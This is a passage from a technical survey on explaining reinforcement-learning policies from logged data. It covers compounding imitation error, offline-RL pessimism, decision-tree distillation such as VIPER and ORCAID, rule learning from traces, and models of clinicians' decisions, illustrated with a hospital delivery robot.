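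Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors of this sort compound, and that the extra cost can grow with the square of the episode's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal argument. Suppose the surrogate errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step for as long as it is on the teacher's path, and never finds its way back after its first error. The robot might slide on a wet floor, for instance, and stop askew with its sensor facing the wall, a position that appears in no log. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is

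$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to go wrong, and the other from the number of steps that each first error spoils. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the averages are:

| Decisions per delivery | Wrong decisions if the robot recovers at once | Wrong decisions if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
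| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 7.23 |

When the number of decisions rises from 20 to 40, a robot that recovers makes twice as many errors, and one that does not makes 3.7 times as many. In general, if each step costs between 0 and 1, a surrogate with error $\varepsilon$ on the teacher's states has a total cost over $H$ steps that exceeds the teacher's by at most $H^2\varepsilon$. Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the extra cost does grow that fast.

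The lost return can grow linearly with the horizon $H$ if $\varepsilon$ is instead the error on the states the surrogate itself visits. To prove this, Ross and colleagues consider a policy in which the surrogate chooses the first $t$ actions and the teacher chooses the rest. Increasing $t$ by one makes a difference only if the two disagree at that step. Let $u$ be the most return that one wrong action can lose when the teacher acts from then on. Each increase then loses at most $u\varepsilon$ on average. After $H$ increases the surrogate chooses every action, so the total loss is at most $uH\varepsilon$.

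If the teacher can straighten up a robot that has slid, $u$ is small and the bound is linear in $H$, but if even the teacher cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert as it learns. DAgger reduces the error on the surrogate's own states, but only by letting the surrogate act, which brings back the risks described in the previous section unless a simulator is available.

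Spencer and colleagues separate three situations by how much a learner can achieve with the log alone. In the easy one, the learner can represent the expert exactly, and enough data will bring its error to zero. They argue that the usual research benchmarks are all of this kind, so good results on them are weak evidence about harder problems. In the hard one, the learner is too simple to represent the expert, and it reaches some states that the expert never visits, so the data don't show how to recover from them. In the intermediate "Goldilocks" regime, the learner is also too simple, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. The ratio $C$ between the learner's states and the expert's is then finite, and the learner falls short of the expert's performance by at most the smaller of $HCu\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$. For $H = 20$, $C = 8$, $u = 1$ and $\varepsilon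 = 0.01$, these are 1.6 and 4. With a simulator, their method, ALICE, removes the factor $C$ without new queries to the expert.

They speculate that real applications often fall into this middle regime. But a very good teacher may well produce the hard regime. If the hospital's robot never slides, its log contains no example of what to do after a slide, so a tree fitted to that log has no basis for choosing an action when its own driving causes one.

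### A kinder verdict on behaviour cloning

Theorists long took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger to behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap is smaller than theorists had thought. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which sums $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded decisions and so heavily penalises a policy for giving a recorded action a low probability. Many practical systems already train with this loss.

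The central step is to count whole episodes instead of single decisions. If the teacher is deterministic, it and the surrogate choose the same actions until their first disagreement, so up to that point they reach the same states with the same probabilities. The share of episodes that contain a disagreement is therefore the same whether the teacher or the surrogate is acting, and switching from the teacher's states to the surrogate's adds no penalty. An episode with a disagreement loses at most $R$, the largest total reward an episode can bring.

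What remains is to make that share small. If the surrogate comes from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the teacher is one of them, and the log holds $n$ episodes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the surrogate earns at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

less than the teacher. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded deliveries and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 1.4% of $R$. The episode's length does not appear in the formula. If every stretch can earn up to one point, then $R = H$, and the loss is at most 0.28 points for a delivery of 20 stretches and 0.56 for one of 40, which is linear growth.

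This is consistent with the table above. A surrogate that errs in 1% of decisions on the teacher's path still goes wrong at least once in 18% of 20-step deliveries. The new result shows that making such errors rare need not take more recorded episodes when the episodes are longer.

The guarantee requires that the policy use the same parameters at every step, that the teacher act deterministically, and that $\Pi$ contain the teacher. With a separate policy for each step, quadratic growth can return. If the teacher randomizes its actions, the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the episode length in the worst case, although linear growth is possible if no single action changes the expected return by much. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues made sure that $\Pi$ contained the teacher by giving the imitator the same network architecture. The imitator's shortfall did not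 grow with episode length for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex teacher.

A small decision tree that stands in for a neural network usually violates the last condition. If even the best tree of the permitted size disagrees with the teacher on a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of decisions, and the loss is the ordinary count of wrong decisions, then the guarantee of Foster and colleagues gains a term proportional to $RH\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$. This term is again quadratic in $H$ when $R = H$, and in general it cannot be improved. For the logarithmic loss, a horizon-free guarantee still holds, but it uses a much stricter measure of misfit, which becomes infinite if the tree rules out an action that the teacher sometimes takes.

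*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, including the example of distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student. Training with the logarithmic loss can pick a student whose squared distance from the teacher, measured between their distributions over whole episodes, is about $H$ times that of the best student available. Changing the loss doesn't remove the problem, because any method that sums a loss over single steps has a factor of at least order $H$ in the worst case. Another kind of estimator avoids the factor, but it needs too much computation to be practical. So fitting a small tree to the log may miss a good one even if it exists.

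A tree also fails if a leaf gives "slow" a probability of 1 and the log contains even one "fast" in that leaf, because the logarithmic loss is then infinite. Each leaf must therefore give every action a nonzero probability. Rohatgi and colleagues smooth the loss to deal with such cases, but this requires the teacher's action probabilities, and so access to the teacher.

### Values for actions that nobody took

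Offline reinforcement learning, unlike behaviour cloning, has to put a value on actions that the log may not contain. A common method, Q-learning, repeatedly adjusts its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$. The maximum, however, runs over every action in $s'$, including those that nobody tried there.

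Suppose the robot's log has 10,000 slow crossings of wet floors, no fast ones, and many fast crossings of dry floors worth 2 points each. A neural network still outputs a value for "fast" on a wet floor, and it may output 2 by generalizing from dry floors. Slow crossings are worth 1 point, so taking the maximum selects "fast". If one fast crossing in ten ends in a slip, the true value is −0.2. Over five wet stretches, the estimated total for driving fast is 10 points, but the robot would average −1, compared with 5 for driving slowly. The estimate stays wrong because offline learning collects no new data to correct it.

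The estimates come out too high even if the guesses are right on average, because maximising keeps overestimates and discards underestimates. Suppose the guess for "fast" is equally likely to be 3 points too high or too low, which makes it 2.8 or −3.2. The maximum of that guess and the 1 point for "slow" is 2.8 half the time and 1 the other half, or 1.9 on average, when the best action is really worth 1. Levine and colleagues therefore name maximising as a second cause of distribution shift, besides the change in the states a new policy visits. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021) explain in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline learning updates values only at the recorded actions, so the values of actions far from the data can be wrong by any amount.

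This affects explanations in two ways. If a teacher learned offline, the explanation "it drives fast because it expects 2 points" may describe the teacher correctly but be false about the floor, and measuring fidelity would not reveal this. An explainer who estimates $Q$ from a log, perhaps to find the moments that mattered, can make the same error whether or not the teacher does.

The usual remedy is pessimism, treating an action as bad unless the log contains evidence that it is good. A designer could subtract 5 points from the value of any action not logged in similar states. The value of "fast" on a wet floor then drops from 2 to −3, and the robot slows down. Blondé and colleagues sort the methods of the time by how they keep an agent close to its data. Some explicitly limit how far the new policy may stray from the recorded behaviour, and others constrain the values. A third group learns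 by weighted imitation, favouring recorded actions that turned out well.

The right amount of pessimism depends on how good the logged behaviour is. Blondé and colleagues re-implemented the leading methods and tested them on data ranging from random behaviour to near-optimal demonstrations. No method performed best at both ends of the range, which they attribute to how strongly each method relies on the logged behaviour already being good. An agent that stays very close to its data does well with an expert's log but badly with a novice's. Blondé and colleagues also built an adjustable method that, in their own tests, did well across the range without information about the quality of the data.

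Pessimism can also make explanations misleading. A pessimistic robot slows down on wet floors because the log contains no fast crossings. A surrogate fitted to it produces the rule "slow if wet", and most readers will conclude that driving fast there is dangerous. The log may contain no evidence of that, and "fast" could even be the better choice, as in the previous section. It would help to print, beside each rule, how often the log contains the action that the rule avoids. Ni and colleagues offer a suitable definition, under which an action belongs to the log's "behavioral support" in a state if its share of the actions recorded there exceeds a small threshold.

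In a 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues described pessimism as still the dominant design principle of offline reinforcement learning, but argued that it is incomplete for policies that will keep learning after deployment, because actions that receive almost no probability during offline training are hard to recover later, even if they would have turned out well. They propose training policies that remember what has happened, keep uncertain actions available, and correct themselves when an action fails. Trying uncertain actions in deployment is exploration on a live system, with the dangers already described. They reply that an adaptive policy can still avoid risk while it uses new evidence, which is plausible for cautious adjustments but less so for actions whose first failure would injure someone.

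Such policies would also be harder to explain from a log. Some forms of adaptation that Ni and colleagues list change the policy's parameters after deployment, which amounts to updating the teacher without a dated release. Others keep the parameters fixed but let the policy's choice depend on what has happened so far. A robot with such a policy might cross its first wet floor fast, slip, and cross the second one slowly. A surrogate that takes only the current wetness and sign as input would predict the same speed both times.

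## Distilling a trained policy into trees and rules

An explainer who can query a trained policy can often turn it into a readable one by *distillation*, which means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. To distill a policy into a decision tree, the explainer collects a list of states and labels each with the action the policy picks there. A tree-fitting program such as CART then tries every question of the form "is this feature above this threshold?", keeps the one that best separates the actions, and repeats the search on each of the two resulting groups of states. The tree depends heavily on which states are on the list. The best-known methods collect them by running the tree in the environment, which an explainer with only a log cannot do.

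### DAgger and VIPER

DAgger collects states over several rounds, so that the list comes to include the situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended it into VIPER, which also gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the environment for several episodes and record the states it visits. The teacher acts in the first round, and the latest tree acts in every later one.
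2. Query the teacher on each of these states to get the action it would take.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Give each state a weight, and draw a new training set in which heavier states turn up more often.
5. Fit a tree to this training set and return to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the best of its trees. DAgger skips step 4 and treats all states alike.

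Only step 1 needs an environment, although choosing the best tree also needs one if "best" means the highest reward. If the tree makes the hospital robot slide and stop askew, as in the previous section, step 1 records that position and step 2 obtains the action the teacher would take to recover from it.

The weight measures how much a mistake could cost. Write $V(s) = Q(s, \pi_T(s))$ for the value of the teacher's own choice. If the tree $g$ picks one action and the teacher takes over afterwards, the expected loss is $V(s) - Q(s, g(s))$. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, summed over the states that the tree itself visits, equal the tree's whole shortfall in return. VIPER simplifies this by treating every mistake as if it were the worst one available:

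$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

This makes no difference when there are two actions, because only one choice is wrong, but with more actions it overstates the harm of mild mistakes. A state in which all actions are about equally good has a weight near zero, so the tree doesn't need to use any splits on it.

In the previous section, a surrogate with error $\varepsilon$ on its own states lost at most $uH\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the largest drop in return a single mistake can cause. Bastani and colleagues replace $u\varepsilon$ with the average weighted error, which is much smaller if the tree is accurate in states where mistakes reduce the return a lot. Their proof needs a convex loss, and the loss of a decision tree isn't convex, so VIPER is a heuristic.

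They also construct a problem in which the policy with higher fidelity to the teacher earns less reward. The agent starts in the middle of a row of states. In an episode of 30 steps, the teacher walks left, turns off just before the end, and earns a reward of 30. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only in the state where the teacher turns off, but it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees in almost every state, but it earns more than 29 at the other end.

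If a teacher outputs action probabilities but no $Q$-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of $Q$. For example, if the robot's network picks "fast" with probability 0.98 and "slow" with 0.02, the weight is $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.9$. This weight measures how much more probable one action is than the other, so it can be large even when the wrong action would do little harm.

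### Fitting once, from the log

Without an environment, the explainer has to use the logged states in place of step 1. It queries the teacher on every logged state, computes the weights, and fits a tree once. If the teacher produced the log, this is the first round of VIPER. If porters produced it, the labels come from the teacher but the states are those the porters encountered.

In this example, the log is the robot's eight stretches, and the teacher is the updated robot from the previous section, which slows down above a wetness of 0.3. It has learned that a fast stretch on a damp or wet floor ends in a slip one time in ten. Its $Q$-values for such a stretch are 1 for "slow" and −0.2 for "fast", which gives a weight of 1.2. Later stretches add the same amount to both values, so they don't affect the weight. On a dry floor, the values are 1 for "slow" and 2 for "fast", and the weight is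 1. The last column shows the weights if the hospital scored a slip at −200 instead of −20.

| Floor | Rows | Recorded speed | Teacher's speed | Weight per row | Weight if a slip costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no sign (0.04 to 0.11) | 4 | fast | fast | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Damp, no sign (0.38) | 1 | fast | slow | 1.2 | 19.2 |
| Wet, sign (0.64 to 0.82) | 3 | slow | slow | 1.2 | 19.2 |

CART puts its threshold halfway between neighbouring values, so it returns "slow if wetness is above 0.245". This rule matches the teacher on all eight rows. If the explainer had used the recorded speeds, as behaviour cloning does, the threshold would have been 0.51, which describes the old robot.

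The weights have made no difference so far because one split fits every row. They matter when the tree is too simple to reproduce all its teacher's choices. Suppose the supervisor wants a rule that porters can check by eye, so the tree may split only on whether there is a sign. The branch for unsigned floors then contains four dry rows labelled "fast", with a total weight of 4, and one damp row labelled "slow", with a weight of 1.2. The branch predicts "fast", and the rule is "slow if there is a sign", with a fidelity of seven in eight. If the penalty for a slip is 200, the damp row's weight rises to 19.2, which exceeds the dry rows' total of 4. Both branches then predict "slow", and the tree shrinks to "always slow", with a fidelity of four in eight. Over these eight stretches, "always slow" loses 4 points of expected reward compared with the teacher, while the sign rule would lose 19.2.

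"Always slow" is the better of the two for driving the robot, but it is useless as a description of how the teacher drives. Weighting makes a tree a safer substitute for the teacher, but sometimes a worse description of it. Anyone who uses weights to explain a policy should therefore also report the unweighted fidelity.

The weights are also harder to obtain from a log. If the explainer can query a teacher that has its own $Q$-values, it can compute the weights from those. Otherwise it may have to estimate $Q$ from the recorded rewards, including the value of the worst action, which is often the one that nobody tried. In the eight rows, the only fast crossing of a damp floor ended in a slip. Using that single outcome as the estimate makes "fast" worth −20 there and raises the weight from 1.2 to 21, which is enough to change the sign rule to "always slow". If the log had no fast crossing of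 a damp floor, a network might estimate 0.8 for "fast", and the weight would fall to 0.2. Weighting also can't help with states that are missing from the log.

### Two ways to add states

An explainer who can query the teacher can also query it on states that nobody recorded, for example by slightly changing recorded ones. *ORCAID* collects states by running the teacher, groups them into clusters, picks cluster centres at random, adds a little noise, and labels each result by querying the teacher. Clustering stops the most frequent situations from dominating the sample. For the robot, altered copies of the rows at 0.11 and 0.38 would include wetness values of 0.27 and 0.32. The teacher picks "fast" at the first and "slow" at the second, which moves the tree's threshold from 0.245 to the correct value of about 0.3.

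Adding noise mostly produces states close to those already in the data. ORCAID disturbs only continuous features, so it would never add or remove a sign. To produce a dry floor with a sign, it would have to lower the wetness reading of a floor that already has one. Even the lowest such reading, 0.64, would have to fall by more than 0.34, which happens in about 1% of draws with ORCAID's standard deviation of 0.15. Larger noise produces impossible states. If the robot had two wetness sensors side by side, independent noise could give readings of 0.2 and 0.7 for the same patch of floor. The network was never trained on such readings, so its output for them is arbitrary, and the tree would use up splits copying it. Noise is also added without regard to where a mistake leads, so it is unlikely to produce the position of a robot that has stopped askew.

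The explainer can instead learn a model of the environment from the log and let the tree act inside it. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the teacher labels the states that the tree reaches. This is DAgger with a learned model in place of the real environment, and it can in principle find the states that the tree's mistakes lead to. But the model is least reliable in those states. If the log has no fast crossings of wet floors, the model may predict that a fast crossing ends like a slow one. The simulated robot then never slides, so the tree gets no labels for how to recover from a slide.

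Prediction errors also accumulate. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of leaving the range of what could really happen, about 6% of simulated deliveries have left it after three steps and about a third after 20. Short runs that start from logged states are therefore safer, but they reveal fewer of the tree's long-term problems. Disturbed states seem better for locating a threshold, and simulated runs seem better for finding where a tree drifts, provided the log contains some drifting.

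An experiment in *ORCAID* suggests that fitting a tree to disturbed states, without further access to an environment, can be enough on an easy task but leave a large gap on a harder one. The full method repeats its steps in a DAgger loop. Without the loop, it fits the tree once to disturbed states, which came from a simulator but could equally have come from a log of the teacher. On Pendulum, a simple balancing task, removing the loop made no difference at any tree depth, and a tree of depth 3 earned 92% of the teacher's reward either way. On Swimmer, a simulated jointed swimmer, a tree of the same depth earned 92% with the loop and 73% without it. Extra depth did not make up for the missing loop, as the reward without it rose only from 70% at depth 1 to 73% at depth 3.

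### What the trees lose

The results below all come from live simulators. Researchers measured each tree's reward by running it in the simulator, and they usually collected its training states there too. Fitting a tree to an old log does not provide this access to the environment.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between fitting once and fitting repeatedly in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear rules and small networks. One method, behaviour cloning, recorded up to 100,000 steps of the teacher acting and fitted the small policy to them once, without weights. This is distillation from a log, except that the data are fresh and plentiful. It did worse than DAgger on both classic control tasks, such as balancing a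 pole, and simulated robots. Kohler and colleagues think this is probably because DAgger trains on the states the small policy itself visits. They did not try a single fit with weights, or a log from a policy other than the teacher.

The evidence that VIPER's weights help is mixed. In the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a 769-node tree for a perfect score with the weights and a 7,967-node tree with plain DAgger. For a score of 20 out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes. Kohler and colleagues also found the weighted method best on Atari games. On classic control, however, they used plain DAgger's policies in their later tests, which suggests that the weights gave no clear advantage there. The two methods weren't compared on equal terms, because the weighted method needs $Q$-values and so could use only some of the teachers. Kohler and colleagues could not use it on the simulated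 robots because the actions were continuous.

How much reward a tree loses depends strongly on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to state-action pairs generated by published neural networks. These are some of the average rewards:

| Task | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
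| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| LunarLander, on-off thrust | 149 | 233 |
| Walker2d (a walking figure) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

On the walking and running tasks, the trees lose about half the reward. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves is the cause. With a larger tree of 9,757 nodes, Bastani and colleagues kept 96% of their teacher's reward on HalfCheetah (4,014 out of 4,189). But their teacher was less than half as good as Ringer and Tokic's, and their tree earned less reward than the smaller one. They may have kept a higher percentage simply because a weaker policy is easier to copy.

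More leaves do not always help, either. In *ORCAID*'s tests on HalfCheetah, ordinary trees reached 47% of the teacher's reward at depth 13 and stayed there at depth 20. Each question in an ordinary tree involves only one feature, but a running gait depends on combinations of joint angles and speeds, which the tree has to approximate in small steps. ORCAID's trees are *oblique*, meaning each question can combine several features, as in "is wetness plus half the slope above 0.6?". Each leaf holds a linear formula for the action instead of a fixed value. With six levels of questions, these trees reached 84% of the teacher's reward.

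On LunarLander with on-off thrust, the tree landed much better than the network, scoring 233 against 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The higher score is an advantage if the tree is meant to replace the network, but a problem if it is meant to explain it. The tree must be making different decisions in some situations that affect the score, so a reader who takes it for a description of the network will overlook whatever makes the network land badly.

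### Logical rules from execution traces

Distilling a policy into a tree requires the policy to label new states. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) instead use inductive logic programming to learn "if-then" rules in formal logic from execution traces, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. This method doesn't need rewards or access to the policy, but someone has to supply the vocabulary for the rules.

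For the hospital robot, a user might define the terms "dry", "damp", "wet" and "sign", and the actions "slow" and "fast". A translation step turns each logged state into the terms that are true of it. Each row of the log then becomes an example that the rules must satisfy. For instance, when the floor is wet and has a sign, the rules must produce "slow" and not "fast". A program called ILASP searches the possible rules for the shortest set that satisfies the examples.

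The vocabulary limits how well any rules can fit. If the user had defined only "sign", the rows at 0.38 and 0.05 would look identical, and no rule could describe a robot that slowed down on one but not the other, however long the log was.

Veronese and colleagues measure the fit with an *activation rate*. For an action $a$, it is the share of the times the agent took $a$ in which the rules also produce $a$:

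$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{number of steps where the agent took } a \text{ and the rules produce } a}{\text{number of steps where the agent took } a}.$$

Suppose the rules are "slow if sign" and "fast if dry". The log contains three slow stretches, all with signs, so the rate for "slow" is 100%. Of the five fast stretches, four were dry and one was damp, so the rate for "fast" is 80%. This rate does not count false alarms. If the first rule were "always slow", it would also fire on the five fast stretches, but the rate for "slow" would still be 100%. A reader therefore also needs the share of a rule's firings that were right, which is three in eight for "always slow". Both figures can be computed from the log.

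A second measure, *feature coverage*, is the percentage of conditions in the rules that mention a given feature. The two rules above contain one condition about the sign and one about wetness, so each feature has a coverage of 50%. But "slow if wet" fits the log exactly as well as "slow if sign", and swapping one for the other changes the coverage of the sign from 50% to zero, although the robot has not changed. Coverage therefore describes the rules, and is informative about the policy only if no equally good rules exist. It also gives a condition the same weight whether its rule fires all the time or hardly ever.

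The main experiments use two simulated tasks with several agents. In the first, two robots fetch requested shelves in a warehouse, each seeing only a few cells around it. One learned rule, put into words, is "move forward if you carry nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north". The activation rate of the full rule set rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules account for less than a third of what the robots do.

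The fit varies by action. The rate for loading a shelf rose markedly during training, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues explain that loading has one purpose, whereas a robot can reach the same position by many routes and can replace a right turn with three left turns. The rules therefore describe what the robots pick up more reliably than how they get there.

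In the second task, two agents guard a target against an adversary that does not know which of two landmarks is the target. The rates for the adversary's vertical moves fell to zero during training because the adversary had almost stopped moving vertically, which left hardly any examples in the data.

Veronese and colleagues tested which features matter by randomly changing the values in one kind of condition, for example from "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and recomputing the activation rate. In the warehouse, the rate fell most when they changed conditions about what the robot carries and where requested shelves are, and least when they changed those about the other robot. This test needs only the log, and it is more informative than coverage because it measures how much each kind of condition affects the fit.

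They also tested the warehouse rules on traces from harder versions of the task, with fewer requested shelves or a larger floor. The rates generally fell, most on the larger floor, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. In the guarding task, moving the landmarks closer together or further apart made less difference. An explainer with logs from two hospitals could run the same comparison without access to either robot.

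### Size, readability and fidelity

A tree of 769 nodes has 385 leaves, and hardly anyone would read 385 rules. Yet if the tree is balanced, following one decision takes at most nine questions. Kohler and colleagues therefore measure both the time a policy takes to compute one action, as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision by hand, and the size of its program in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. They first write every policy as plain step-by-step code, so that a network's arithmetic isn't hidden in library calls. By these measures, a single decision is easier to follow in a tree than in a neural network, but a small network can be easier to read in full than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

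The type of policy with the best balance of reward and simplicity varied by task. It was a small network for LunarLander and a tree for Pong. In Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 features, none of the small policies solved the task.

Oblique trees need fewer questions, but "is wetness plus half the slope above 0.6?" is harder to picture than "is the floor wet?". *ORCAID* asked six language models to rate the readability of its rules, and the models mostly preferred the rules to ordinary trees. Its evaluation included no human readers. Ringer and Tokic count leaves instead, but acknowledge that people may find a larger tree clearer than a smaller one if its features are easier to understand.

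The study starts from a large tree and makes it smaller. Its most successful method runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, and removes a batch of the least-used ones. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change unless the reward has fallen too far, in which case it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. On CartPole, this reduced the tree to six leaves without loss of performance. On LunarLander with continuous thrust, the tree's reward fell from 90% of the teacher's with 1,024 leaves to 52% with 116, then rose to 78% with 32.

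Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) object to this whole approach in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, because shrinking a finished policy causes a loss of information that training did not account for. They train trees directly on reward and report an average of about 50 nodes, compared with about 1,000 for VIPER. Such a tree is a new policy, so it does not explain the original.

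With only a log, an explainer can still count how often each node is used by passing the logged states through the tree, but cannot run the reward check. That check matters because, as Ringer and Tokic point out, some rarely used nodes are crucial. In a hospital where 1% of logged stretches are wet and unsigned, the node that handles them would be among the first pruned. A reasonable substitute for the check is to hold back some whole deliveries and accept a cut only if the weighted disagreement with the teacher on those deliveries stays small. If the robot's tree shrinks from 40 leaves to four and its fidelity falls from 99% to 97%, the smaller tree may well be the better explanation, as long as the extra errors are on dry floors, where each carries a one-point penalty.

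## Recovering the rules behind recorded human decisions

Hospital records show what doctors measured and what they prescribed, but an explainer cannot go back to an old case, change one reading and see whether the doctor decides differently. This rules out the distillation described in the previous section, which needs a teacher to label new states. The explainer has to fit a readable model to the recorded actions, which is behaviour cloning restricted to readable models. Each recorded action is also a single draw, often from one of many doctors who might have treated the same patient differently.

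### No reward, and more than one visit

Patient records list temperatures, scans and doses, but they seldom include a numerical measure of how well a decision turned out. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, rule out ordinary reinforcement learning for this reason. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the missing reward from the behaviour, but it usually assumes that the doctor acts optimally. Many different rewards also fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Even the right reward would describe only what the doctor wants to achieve, so the reader would still have to work out which measurements lead to which prescription.

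Doctors also remember earlier visits. Pace and colleagues built a simulated clinic in which the doctor treats a patient who has tested positive at any of the last three visits, including today's. If each test is positive with probability 0.3, independently of the others, then $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$ of the patients who test negative today get treatment because of an earlier result. A tree that has only today's test as input can predict the doctor's decisions for these patients with at most 51% accuracy, however many records it learns from.

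The simplest remedy is to give the model the whole history, but the list of past readings grows with every visit and soon becomes too long to read. The three methods below each compress the history differently.

### Memory as a belief about the disease

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, describe INTERPOLE, a method first published in 2021. It represents the history as the doctor's belief $b_t$, which gives a probability to each of a few disease states. After action $a_t$ and result $z_t$, the belief changes to

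$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_s b_t(s)\,\hat T(s' \mid s, a_t)\,\hat O(z_t \mid a_t, s'),$$

where $\hat T$ is how likely the doctor thinks the disease is to move from one state to another, and $\hat O$ is how likely they think each result is in each state. Both may be wrong about the world, because they are meant to describe the doctor.

Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and that a test is negative for 10% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. After a negative result, the doctor's probability of illness is $0.05/(0.05+0.45) = 10\%$. If the test actually misses 30% of ill patients, the correct figure is 25%. A doctor who requires 90% certainty that a patient is healthy would send this patient home, but an explainer who assumed that the doctor knew the true error rate would conclude that 75% certainty was enough. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a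 similar case, in which a doctor trusted a test too much. Their method, INTERPOLE, recovered the doctor's threshold of about 90%, while a method that first learned the test's true error rates estimated it at about 70%.

To turn beliefs into actions, INTERPOLE gives each action $a$ a point $\mu_a$ in the space of beliefs:

$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_{a'} \rVert^2}}.$$

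The most probable action is the one whose point lies nearest to the current belief, and a larger $\eta$ makes the switch between actions more abrupt. The learning algorithm starts by guessing all these quantities and estimates how probable each disease state was at each visit. It then adjusts the quantities to better fit the recorded results and actions, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

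Hüyük and colleagues used INTERPOLE to predict whether doctors would order an MRI scan for 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), who had visits every six months. The disease states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. They measured accuracy partly by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random visit with a scan than to a random visit without one. Guessing scores 0.5. INTERPOLE scored 0.60, against 0.61 for a recurrent neural network (a black box that also carries a memory from visit to visit) and 0.51 to 0.54 for three other methods. INTERPOLE was readable with almost no loss of accuracy here, but neither model predicted scans well.

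Hüyük and colleagues concluded from the estimated beliefs that 6.5% of patients seemed to have been diagnosed late, because a delayed scan was immediately followed by near-certainty of decline, and that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the belief much. Both figures depend on the estimated beliefs, which nobody can check against what the doctors really thought. Nine clinicians from four countries reviewed INTERPOLE's output. All nine preferred its account of a patient's history to the raw record, and seven preferred its decision boundaries to a reward function. These preferences show that the output is pleasant to read, but they are not evidence that it is correct. Hüyük and colleagues say that INTERPOLE does not identify a doctor's real intentions.

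### Memory as a place in a tree

Pace and colleagues object that INTERPOLE does not show how individual readings affect decisions. This objection is fair, and their own method, POETREE, addresses it with a decision tree that branches on the readings. They also say INTERPOLE cannot represent doctors who scan patients with mild impairment but stop once dementia is certain. This seems too strong, because a single straight boundary can separate one corner of a triangle of beliefs from the other two.

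POETREE's trees are *soft*. An ordinary tree sends a patient left or right at each question, but a soft tree sends the patient right with probability

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $x$ holds the inputs and the algorithm learns $w$ and $b$. For example, a question about temperature might use $\sigma(2(\text{temperature} - 38))$. A patient at 38.5 °C then goes right with probability 0.73. If the right leaf prescribes antibiotics with probability 0.9 and the left leaf with 0.2, the overall probability is $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.2 = 0.71$. Small changes to $w$ and $b$ change this number smoothly, so the whole tree can learn by gradient descent, as a neural network does. Every patient also contributes a little to every leaf, which helps when there are only a few thousand of them.

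The tree grows during training:

1. Start with a small tree and train it.
2. Split a leaf in two and train only the new parts.
3. Keep the split if it improves predictions on held-back patients, and otherwise undo it.
4. When no further split helps, train the whole tree again and cut off branches that few patients reach.

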